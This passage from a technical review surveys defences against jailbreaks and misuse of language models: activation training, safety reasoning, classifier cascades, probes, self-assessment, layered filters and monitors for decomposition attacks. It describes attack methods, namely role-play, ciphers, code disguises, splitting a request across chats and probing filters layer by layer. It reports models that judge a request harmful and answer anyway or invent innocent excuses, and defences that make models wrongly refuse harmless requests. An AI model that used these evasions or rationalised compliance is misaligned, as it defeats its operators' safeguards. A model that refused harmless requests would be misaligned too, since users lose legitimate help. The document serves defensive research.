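A developer with access to the model's weights can train its internal signals directly. HARC, the method of Chua and colleagues, tries to make the harmfulness and refusal directions active together, so that an attack has to suppress both. For a harmful training prompt, the main part of the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

max(0, *m* − *h*) + max(0, *m* − *r*)

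*h* and *r* measure how closely the model's activations line up with the harmfulness and refusal directions, on a scale from −1 to 1, and *m* is the target for both on harmful prompts. If *m* is 0.5 and a harmful prompt gives *h* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1, the loss is 0.4, all of it because *r* is below the target. For a harmless prompt, training pushes both values down to zero or below. HARC applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case the model detects the harm only while writing. Other loss terms train the model to refuse explicitly and keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

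The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-7B. RepBend is an earlier method that also alters internal activity.

| Training | DeepInception success | CodeAttack success | Harmless XSTest requests refused | Coding test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.7% | 41.7% | 9.1% | 64.0% |
| Plain refusals | 9.0% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 59.1% |
| RepBend | 0.3% | 2.5% | 100% | 64.6% |
| HARC | 1.0% | 34.0% | 2.6% | 68.3% |
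| HARC plus preference training | 23.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 64.0% |

HARC nearly eliminated the fictional attack while also reducing wrongful refusals, an unusually good result. It was far less effective against requests disguised as code. CodeAttack's success rate fell only from 35% to 29% on Llama-3.1-8B, though it fell from 69% to 24% on the 70-billion-parameter version.

When an attack lowers the harmfulness signal, HARC's effect seems to depend on whether the refusal signal remains active. PAIR leaves it active, and HARC cut PAIR's success rate on Qwen from 75% to 14%. CodeAttack lowers both signals, and after HARC training, the model's internal representations of CodeAttack prompts and answers were still much like those of harmless ones.

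Chua and colleagues say this happens because HARC can only amplify an existing signal, but that doesn't quite follow from their loss. The slope of *h* is steepest when the activation is at right angles to the harmfulness direction, which is close to where CodeAttack's prompts lie. Training on those prompts, labelled as harmful, should therefore have a strong effect on their activations. A simpler explanation is that HARC wasn't trained on them, since its training data had no overlap with the test prompts.

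The researchers suggest including disguised prompts when calculating the directions, but they have not tested this. It might well stop CodeAttack, but HARC would then depend on covering the known forms of disguise, like any other training on restructured examples.

Adding preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, to HARC cut CodeAttack's success rate to 6% on Llama. But it raised wrongful refusals on a second test from 8% to almost 20%, and on Qwen, PAIR succeeded more often than it did with HARC alone. Developers should not assume that a combination that works on one model will work on another.

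### Longer reasoning before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, which gives them a chance to decode a request and then judge it. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. As the models used more computation for reasoning, the success rates of many attacks fell towards zero, with important exceptions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models can benefit too, but that longer reasoning made them less robust when the intermediate steps were accessible. An operator who exposes those steps may lose the benefit.

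According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, and when the model is already fairly robust. A developer who has trained a model on few unusual request forms should therefore expect less from longer reasoning on those forms.

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison by type of attack. They trained models on the same plain harmful requests in two ways, with direct refusals or with step-by-step safety reasoning that ends in a refusal. These are the attack success rates:

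| Attack | 8B, direct refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, direct refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompts | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Self Cipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |
| PAIR | 96% | 68% | 94% | 58% |

The Self Cipher attack combines a role-play about ciphers with examples in ordinary language. Despite its name, it encodes nothing, so its result doesn't show that reasoning helps against encoding. Only the past-tense attack mainly changes the form of the request, and that change is mild. The table is therefore strong evidence that reasoning helps against role-play, but only modest evidence that it helps against restructuring.

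A model can also reason its way to a hidden request without judging whether to answer it. Suppose a reader scatters the forbidden question through a list of invented book titles. A model that reasons for longer is more likely to find the question, but it may treat finding it as the whole puzzle and then name the murderer.

A model may label a request harmful and still answer it. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a partly trained model described a role-play request as illegal and harmful, then answered it. Another version gave its own draft a safety score of zero and still used it. Training the model to reason without such a self-check barely reduced the success rate of role-play prompts, from 31.5% to 30%. Adding a self-check cut it to 11%, and requiring the answer to follow from the self-check cut it to 4.5%.

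*The Cost of Thinking* (2025) reports that models with a thinking mode follow the same pattern, calling a request "illegal" or "unethical" and then answering it for "educational purposes". In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), models trained to reason about mathematics or code invented innocent explanations for plainly harmful requests, even without a jailbreak. Adding a small amount of safety reasoning to their training largely fixed this.

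*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In four open reasoning models, a simple classifier given the model's internal activity at the first token of reasoning could usually predict whether the model would refuse. Once the model had written a fifth of its reasoning, different continuations rarely led to different decisions. The text sometimes shifted between refusing and complying, but 71% to 92% of those shifts had no significant effect on the outcome.

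If that also holds for reconstruction attacks, a model could decide to comply before it has reassembled the request. Ri and colleagues did not test this separately. An early prediction is not always a fault, since many requests are easy to judge immediately. The models they tested were also fairly small, so a frontier model may make better use of its reasoning.

They tested each of the four models with nine defences meant to improve safety reasoning, and none of the 36 combinations reduced both harmful compliance and wrongful refusals. On Qwen3-8B, for example, ThinkSafe cut harmful compliance from 87% to 31% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 6% to 45%. Most of the defences made the models more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

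### Harmless code, puzzles and translations

A model that judges the underlying request should still write ordinary code, solve logic puzzles and translate texts. Intent-FT reduced wrongful refusals on XSTest for Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, and HARC reduced them for both of its main models. But XSTest uses harmless prompts with alarming wording, so neither result shows how these models respond to a harmless cipher or chart.

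Scores on coding and mathematics tests are limited evidence of whether a defence has harmed normal use. HARC left Llama's coding score almost unchanged, at 61% compared with 62%, and Intent-FT changed scores on mathematical word problems by about two points at most. But RepBend also kept its normal coding score while refusing every harmless XSTest request, so a good coding score does not rule out wrongful refusals. Training can also damage the tested abilities themselves. Han and colleagues report that the older form of consistency training cut one model's scores in science, mathematics and following instructions to single digits and made it refuse too much.

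There is little evidence on how these defences affect logic puzzles and translation, so we can mostly only infer the effects from how the defences work. SAID tells the model to ignore the wrapping around a request, but in a translation request that wrapping includes the task itself, the instruction to translate. If a reader asks for a French version of a villain's threatening letter, the model might wrongly conclude that the user wants to threaten someone. Intent-FT could lead to a similar mistake with a puzzle about how a poisoner avoided being caught.

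The bookshop's harmless test requests should therefore include translations, alibi puzzles and short programs about the novel. Sending about 300 of each kind before and after adding a defence would usually be enough to detect a rise in wrongful refusals from 1% to 5%.

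## How to build filters that read the whole exchange

Even a well-trained model will answer some restructured requests, so the safety filters around it still matter. When separate filters check the input and the output, each misses some attacks. The bookshop's input filter misses a question scattered through a list of book titles, and its output filter misses a name spelled out by the first letters of a poem. A request that combines the two changes can get past both filters, although anyone who read the question and the answer together could work out what happened.

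### Training a filter from written rules

The best-documented attempt to build stronger filters is Anthropic's, and its first generation still used separate filters for requests and answers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic began with a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow or block. For example, the filters should allow recipes for mustard but block recipes for mustard gas. Claude then wrote many requests and answers of each kind, including versions in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained an input classifier and an output classifier on these examples, along with harmless queries from a contractor to reduce false alarms.

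With written rules, a developer can change a rule and generate new training data without waiting for real attacks. The bookshop could write a rule against any content that lets a reader work out who is arrested, then generate charts, poems and translations that break the rule and others that don't. But the filter would still mainly learn the forms that somebody thought to generate.

In Anthropic's best-known test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a single attack that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions past a prototype filter, and none found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation. An updated version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computation by about 23% and the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal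 figure is rough because it amounts to only 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and the increase was not statistically significant.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the system for a week. Four participants got answers to all eight test questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The most successful methods included role-play, ciphers that got past the output filter, and harmless words substituted for dangerous ones. Participants had an easier task than real attackers because they had an automatic grader to check whether the answers they got were good enough, and Anthropic did not update the filters during the test.

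### Judging the answer together with the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation, which Anthropic designed after further tests of the first showed that reconstruction attacks got past the input filter and output obfuscation got past the output filter. A filter can recognise some disguises, such as a standard encoding, from the answer alone. Harder ones can be understood only by reading the request too, for example when the user and the model have agreed on innocent names for dangerous chemicals. Disguises like these can make the model much less accurate. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam, from 74% to 32% and 49%, but the gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

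The remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that produced it. It first checks the prompt alone. As the model writes, it checks each new batch of tokens along with everything before it, and can stop the answer partway. In the bookshop, such a filter would have both the request for a custody chart and the grid of marks, so it could interpret a mark in the last row. It should also help against scattered questions, because Cunningham and colleagues found that the model often reassembles the pieces in its answer, in a form that resembles the ciphers the filter has already learned to block.

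The researchers gave their existing input classifier the answers as well, rather than training a new filter. This took about 50% more compute than the two separate filters, because a larger model now had to read every answer. Operators whose input filter is built on a language model can try the same approach.

To compare the designs, Anthropic paid people to attack them and counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against separate filters and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. This is weak evidence that the exchange classifier is harder to break, because a result at least this favourable to it would occur about one time in four even if both systems were equally easy to break. The two systems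 also protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

A prompt that fools the input filter may also fool a second filter that reads the same prompt. For this reason, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, a study of layered defences by FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, kept the user's text away from their output filter. An exchange classifier gains context but loses this separation. Cunningham and colleagues note that an operator could run an output-only filter alongside it, but they tested the exchange classifier by itself. For a dangerous subject, the extra filter is probably worth adding.

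### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the expensive filter

A two-stage cascade reduces the cost. A cheap filter checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate, more expensive one. The average cost per exchange is

average cost = cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage

If the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and escalates 5% of traffic to a second stage that uses 50, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units per exchange. Running the second stage on everything would use 50.

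The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it escalates exchanges instead of refusing them. In this example, 50,000 exchanges per million go to the second stage, and users notice nothing unless that stage also flags the exchange. But the second stage cannot catch an attack it never receives. If the first stage escalates 95% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches only about 90% of all attacks. The first stage's threshold therefore has to be low.

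Cunningham and colleagues set their first stage to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests, which meant escalating about 10% of traffic. The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second. If running the second stage on all traffic took 1 unit of compute, the cascade would take 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, with 77% of that used by the first stage. Escalating less traffic would have saved little, so further savings had to come from a first stage that used less compute.

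The original exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the whole system. An updated second-stage classifier accounts for a factor of three in that saving, and the cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of these attacks drew detailed enough answers to all the questions to count as universal, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and substantial effort.

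OpenAI has used a first stage that checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject, such as biology, while Anthropic's first stage checks for jailbreak attempts. Checking the subject is simpler, but a disguise that hides the subject could keep an exchange from reaching the second stage.

### Probes on the protected model

The first stage that needs the least computation is a linear probe, which reuses activations the protected model has already computed. The probe multiplies each number in the activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score, *z*. The estimated probability of harm is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*), so a score of zero means 50%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000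 times as many.

A probe that checks an answer as the model writes it is difficult to train, because each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose the custody chart has 30 rows and only the last one reveals the ending. The exchange is labelled "harmful", but the first 29 rows are harmless and could equally belong to a harmless chart. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on those rows, because the same text appears under both labels.

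Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token could not trigger a flag. They also weighted the training error at each position *t* by how harmful the probe already considered that position:

weight at *t* = e^(*z* at *t*) ÷ sum of e^*z* over all positions

If three parts of the chart score −2, −1 and 3, their weights are 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.6%. Training then concentrates on the last part and hardly penalises the probe for treating the first two as harmless. The weighting also penalises false alarms, because a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange gets nearly all the weight.

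They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks they had not used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost as well as the second, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The attacks were recorded, so the attackers could not adapt to the probe.

A model's internal representations may be easier to manipulate than Anthropic suggests. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, claims that manipulating them is "much harder" than manipulating the model's output. But in experiments by Chua and colleagues, requests disguised as code barely registered on the harmfulness direction of two small models. Anthropic's probe uses more information, since it reads every layer and covers the answer as well as the request. However, the published results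 aren't broken down by attack type, so they don't show whether it handles code better. McKenzie and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers evaded monitors of this kind.

There is better evidence that a probe and a separate classifier make different mistakes. Their scores on attack attempts were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and averaging their scores let through fewer attacks than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for the average using the same data they tested it on, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

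### How well the combined system worked

The final system uses a probe to check every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the threshold for blocking is zero, and the probe gives both a chemistry student's question and a disguised weapons request a score of 1. If the classifier gives the student's question −3, the final score is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.8, and the answer goes through. If it gives the weapons request 2, the final score is 0.55 + 0.9 = 1.45, and the system blocks it. The classifier can therefore correct the probe's false alarms on science.

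The table compares the four designs. The refusal figures are for production traffic, and the costs are relative to the separate filters.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Refusals per million exchanges | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 730 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 380 | 150% |
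| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 360 | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 500 | 3.5% |

The final system's refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the filter scored real traffic alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%. At that rate, it would refuse 500 of every million harmless exchanges, compared with 3,800 at the 0.38% reported for the first generation. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop.

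The two figures are not directly comparable, because the older one is an uncertain estimate from 5,000 conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first-generation design and measured it, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. On that basis, refusals fell by about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. The 0.05% also includes any requests that the filter was right to flag, so the number of harmless requests refused should be somewhat lower than 500.

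The headline saving also depends on the baseline. The final system costs about 40 times less than the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four designs, and about 29 times less than the separate filters. A buyer may find it more useful to know that Anthropic estimates the system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that got at least half the usual detail on all eight questions. They also define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain. The vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight questions, so it was universal by the second definition.

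A single discovery is also too few for a precise rate, since it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28 per million attempts, above the measured rate for separate filters. Together, the three designs that read the whole exchange had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for separate filters. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the same direction 4% to 5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, although the classifiers, test questions and prizes also changed.

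Hours of human testing are also becoming a less reliable guide to a filter's strength. Within 24 to 48 hours, an automated search described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 comparisons on the company's production biology filters.

None of these figures applies to traffic that bypasses the filter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off blocking and logging. Flagged conversations never reached a reviewer, and Anthropic later had to run another model over the raw transcripts to look for harmful ones. An operator can guard against this by regularly sending a known forbidden request through every route to the model, including internal tools and contractor accounts, and checking that the filter blocks and records it.

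### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* argues that detecting misuse is itself a capability, so developers should use more powerful models for it. But having a powerful model read every conversation a second time is expensive.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with one sentence of explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model's processed form of the conversation is still in memory, so the system only has to process the instruction and generate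 a few words of output. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), the assessment adds less than 2% to the computation, is hidden from users and stays out of the rest of the conversation.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed, including any that were well disguised.

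A false positive rate of 1% is 20 times the refusal rate of the final classifier system. That would be far too high for automatic blocking, but it is workable for sorting conversations for later review, because reviewers can start with the conversations that have the highest priority scores.

凤凰网 reports another reason not to use self-assessment for blocking. When Anthropic tested it as a live block, the attack success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could tell when they had triggered it, reword their requests and try again. Using it after the fact doesn't give attackers that signal, but it doesn't stop the first harmful answer either.

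Self-assessment seems to improve as models do. At the same false positive rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, according to 凤凰网. Detection of cyberattacks or fraud barely fell when Anthropic removed all examples of them from the training data. This is encouraging for unfamiliar forms of request too, but detecting new subjects in plain language doesn't show that a model can detect familiar subjects in disguise.

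O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that an attack may fool the model's assessment if it has already fooled the model. A small separate filter understands less, but the attack has not already fooled it. The objection is reasonable, though answering a request and assessing it are different tasks. The small models that Chua and colleagues tested often registered harm while answering, and a later assessment could use that signal. Since the signal was weaker for requests disguised as code, self-assessment may well work less well against structural attacks than against personas, but nobody has published that comparison.

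The best evidence for self-assessment so far is what it has added to Anthropic's other layers. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and helped the company improve its other classifiers. According to 凤凰网, it found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. An operator who adopts self-assessment should keep a separate filter for blocking, as O'Shei also recommends.

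### Hiding which layer blocked a request

A layered defence is weaker if attackers can tell which layer blocked them. Someone who knows that the input filter blocked a message can work on getting past that filter alone, then move on to the next layer. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, a layered defence that had stopped every ordinary attack on a set of very dangerous requests failed on 71% of them when attackers could see which layer had blocked them, and on 33% when they could not.

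These percentages do not apply directly to Anthropic's system. The tested defence consisted of small open-weight models, and none of its filters read the whole exchange or checked answers as they were being written. However, the researchers set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless test queries, a far stricter setting than most operators could accept. They also report finding weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their components separately.

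They make several recommendations:

- Make all refusals look alike, whichever layer produced them. One way is to have the protected model write the refusal even when a filter made the decision.
- Send a request through every stage even after an early one has flagged it, so that a quick refusal does not identify the input filter.
- Keep the filter models private, and do not release close relatives of them or offer them as a public moderation service, because attackers can practise on those.
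- Train the filters on private data or build them from an unreleased model, so that attacks developed on public models are less likely to work.

The first recommendation has a drawback for honest users. A student whose harmless chart gets a vague refusal cannot tell whether to reword the request or give up. The bookshop can at least log which layer blocked the request, so that staff can handle complaints and correct false alarms.

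Few requests are flagged, so sending them through the remaining stages adds little computation. Cascades have a related weakness that is harder to fix. An exchange that goes to the second stage may take noticeably longer than one that doesn't. Running both stages on every exchange would hide this difference, but would raise the computation in the earlier example from 3.5 units to 51. Adding a small fixed delay to every answer would take much less computation, but users would have to tolerate it.

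### What a weaker filter cannot do

All these designs try to filter well enough with little compute. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that there are models for which an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no input filter much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can set quickly but that nobody else can solve without a long series of steps. A standard example is to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret primes. With *n* = 3 × 11 = 33, starting from 2 and squaring five times gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Five squarings raise 2 to the power 32, but they can replace 32 with its remainder after division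 by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, which is 12. Dividing 2¹² by 33 also leaves a remainder of 4. The shortcut saves no work in this small example, but even for a million squarings the reduced power would be below 20. If the primes are too large to find, everyone else has to do all million squarings.

Ball and colleagues encrypt a harmful request using the solution of such a puzzle as the key, then hide both the puzzle and the encrypted request in the random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and follow it, but a much faster filter doesn't, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

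Besides the puzzles, the theorem depends on three conditions. The filter must be much faster than the model, it must not have access to the model's internals while in use, and the model must be one that Ball and colleagues construct for the purpose. They concede that this model's behaviour may be contrived. No developer would deliberately build an assistant that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. But they point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned out to matter, such as a flaw in Ethereum contracts that once seemed theoretical and in 2016 cost its victims more than $60 million. That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it is not evidence that any existing model has the weakness.

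The theorem therefore rules out only a guarantee that would hold for every possible model. It does not show that filters are useless or that they must miss many real attacks. Wei and colleagues described a similar gap in practice, where a strong model can read an encoding that a weaker filter cannot. An operator can narrow that gap with a better filter, but the theorem's gap remains as long as the filter is much faster than the model.

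Two of Anthropic's methods fall outside the theorem's conditions. A probe reads the model's internals, and self-assessment uses the model itself, so it is not weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come only from filters outside the model. This supports using methods like these but doesn't prove that they work.

An exchange classifier receives the answer as well as the prompt, so the theorem about prompts does not cover it. A separate theorem does, and it holds even for a filter that runs for longer than the model. But that theorem applies only where harm is hard to recognise, and Ball and colleagues accept that filtering outputs is easy otherwise. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client. The bookshop is close to the easy case, since a filter given the ending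 can check whether an answer reveals it.

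## How to detect harm spread over many requests or accounts

An exchange classifier can catch a forbidden question that the model reassembles within one conversation. In a decomposition attack, the user combines the answers instead, so the model never has to write the forbidden answer.

Suppose the early chapters of the mystery establish that the murderer is left-handed, owns a grey coat and has a key to the library. A reader who wants the ending asks the bookshop's assistant which characters are left-handed. In a second chat, the reader asks who owns a grey coat, and in a third, who has a library key. Each answer lists several people, but only one name is on all three lists. No single answer gives away the ending, so even a filter that compares each answer with the ending finds no match.

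### Why judging one message at a time fails

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define the attack formally. The user has a harmful goal *h* and sends requests *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₖ such that

- no single request *q*ᵢ achieves *h*, and
- all the requests together achieve *h*.

This definition allows some requests to be harmful in themselves. For example, a reader might ask for the murderer's motive, which is a spoiler even without the name. The hardest case for a defender is the bookshop case, where every piece is harmless by itself.

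*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 tasks for AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as databases and messaging systems. Each task is harmful as a whole, needs several dependent steps and is too hard for a weak model that lacks safety training. Leading commercial agents refused most of the tasks when given them whole, but refused far fewer of the separate steps. Three guard models, which are classifiers trained to spot unsafe text, each labelled about 97% of the steps harmless when given one step at a time.

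A better classifier would not solve this because, as with the custody chart, honest users and attackers can send exactly the same words. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a real case in which fraudsters used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. The fraudsters asked for text such as cover letters and answers to interview questions, which most people want for honest reasons.

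In the same study, the pieces of decomposed requests were harder to detect than ordinary jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, had an AUC of 0.60 on the pieces and 0.71 on the ordinary prompts. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training the model on examples of both raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

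Their test set, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, also tests whether decomposition gives an attacker anything new. It keeps only questions that safety-trained models refuse, that weak models get wrong, and on which strong models without such safeguards agree. Of 4,800 candidate biology questions, 50 met these criteria. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, but a decomposition attack using GPT-5 answered 50.6% correctly. Fifty multiple-choice questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

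### How weak evidence adds up

A monitor that remembers earlier requests can combine signals that mean little separately. The rule for combining independent evidence is

odds after *n* requests = starting odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ

Each *L* is how many times more likely an attacker is than an honest user to send that request. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an attacker, so the starting odds are 1 to 999, and an attacker is twice as likely as an honest user to send each request. After one request, the probability that the user is an attacker is 0.2%. After seven, the odds are 2⁷ = 128 to 999, a probability of about 11%. Three more requests bring it to just over 50%.

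The calculation depends heavily on each request being independent evidence. A student writing an essay about the clues may well ask about left-handedness, coats and keys in a row, so the questions after the first add little evidence of harm. If the first request doubles the odds but each of the next six raises them by only 10%, the probability after seven requests is about 0.35%, not 11%. A monitor that treats every related question as independent evidence will flag people who are just working on a project.

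### Judging the conversation so far

The simplest monitor with a memory judges each new request together with everything before it in the conversation. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. They used DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 question-answering, image-generation and agent tasks, each with a decomposed version. Without a monitor, the decomposed versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. A small model with a carefully written prompt, judging the requests cumulatively, had a defence success rate of 93%. It did better than Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%.

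The researchers also mixed in many unrelated requests and used automated attacks, and they report that the monitors remained robust. They call defending against this kind of attack "surprisingly easy".

Pramod and colleagues partly tested this by running nine of these monitoring prompts on Gemma 4, an open model from Google, with false positives limited to 10%. Five of the prompts caught 93% to 95% of the harmful conversations. The other four could not meet the limit at any threshold because they gave too many harmless conversations the highest possible score. When they inserted harmless requests into about half the gaps between harmful ones, the share caught by each of the five prompts that met the limit fell by one to five percentage points. Cumulative judging therefore seems to tolerate some dilution, but its performance depends heavily on the prompt.

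### Whether the flag comes at the right time

These results count a flag as a success even if the monitor raised it long before anything harmful happened. To study when monitors raise flags, Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 transcripts of conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. Some contain decomposition attacks, others contain prompt injections, and the rest are harmless or end in a refusal.

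Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the final goal. In one 72-message transcript, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a flag at message 14 is too early and one at message 71 is too late to stop the theft.

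They tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows how five of them performed against the decomposition attacks, with Gemma 4 as the monitor and a false positive rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Attacks flagged at any time | Attacks first flagged inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
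| The agent's latest action, given the conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that a model has picked out | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |
| User and tool messages only, with a prompt from Chen, Joshi and colleagues | 0.95 | 94% | 14% |

The monitor with the best AUC had almost the worst timing. AUC uses only the highest score in a transcript, wherever it occurs, so a monitor can separate harmful conversations from harmless ones perfectly and still raise every flag at the wrong moment. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, and no monitor flagged more than 3% of attacks late.

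The early flags occur mainly because some monitors score the user's messages as well as the agent's, and the window excludes the user's harmful request. These monitors flag the request one message before the agent agrees to it. When the researchers counted only the scores on the agent's messages, the share of the whole-conversation monitor's flags that fell inside the window rose from 17% to 41%.

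The other reason is that monitors flag preparation. The researchers examined 21 early flags and found that 18 were on steps such as drafting a forged document, which their definition does not count as harm until the agent uses it. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and only one was plainly a mistake. A human reviewer might want a warning about a forged document, so the low timing scores partly reflect a strict definition. But an operator who automatically stops the agent at the first flag will often stop it before there is clear evidence of harm.

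The timing scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best threshold using the same transcripts they scored. When thresholds were set on separate harmless transcripts, the share inside the window fell from 43% to 21% for the monitor that judges actions in context. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated tool results, and another labelled where most of the windows open. A third model labelled 40 of the transcripts and marked exactly the same opening message in only 27.

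The transcripts are probably also easier to catch than the bookshop's attack. Raters found a concretely harmful action in 1,059 of the 1,164 decomposed attacks, which helps explain why a monitor that judged only the latest message had an AUC of 0.90. A monitor that does well on these transcripts may do much worse on attacks where each step is harmless on its own.

The researchers also tested refusals by copying the harmful transcripts and having the agent refuse at the moment it would otherwise have committed to harm. Monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies on most models, often because of something earlier in the conversation. These flags are false alarms if the aim is to stop the agent, but a refused request may be worth recording if the aim is to keep track of an account.

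### How many alarms are real

A 10% false positive rate may look acceptable in a benchmark where half the conversations are harmful. Suppose instead that a service has 10,000 sessions, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of those. Lowering the false positive rate changes the result as follows:

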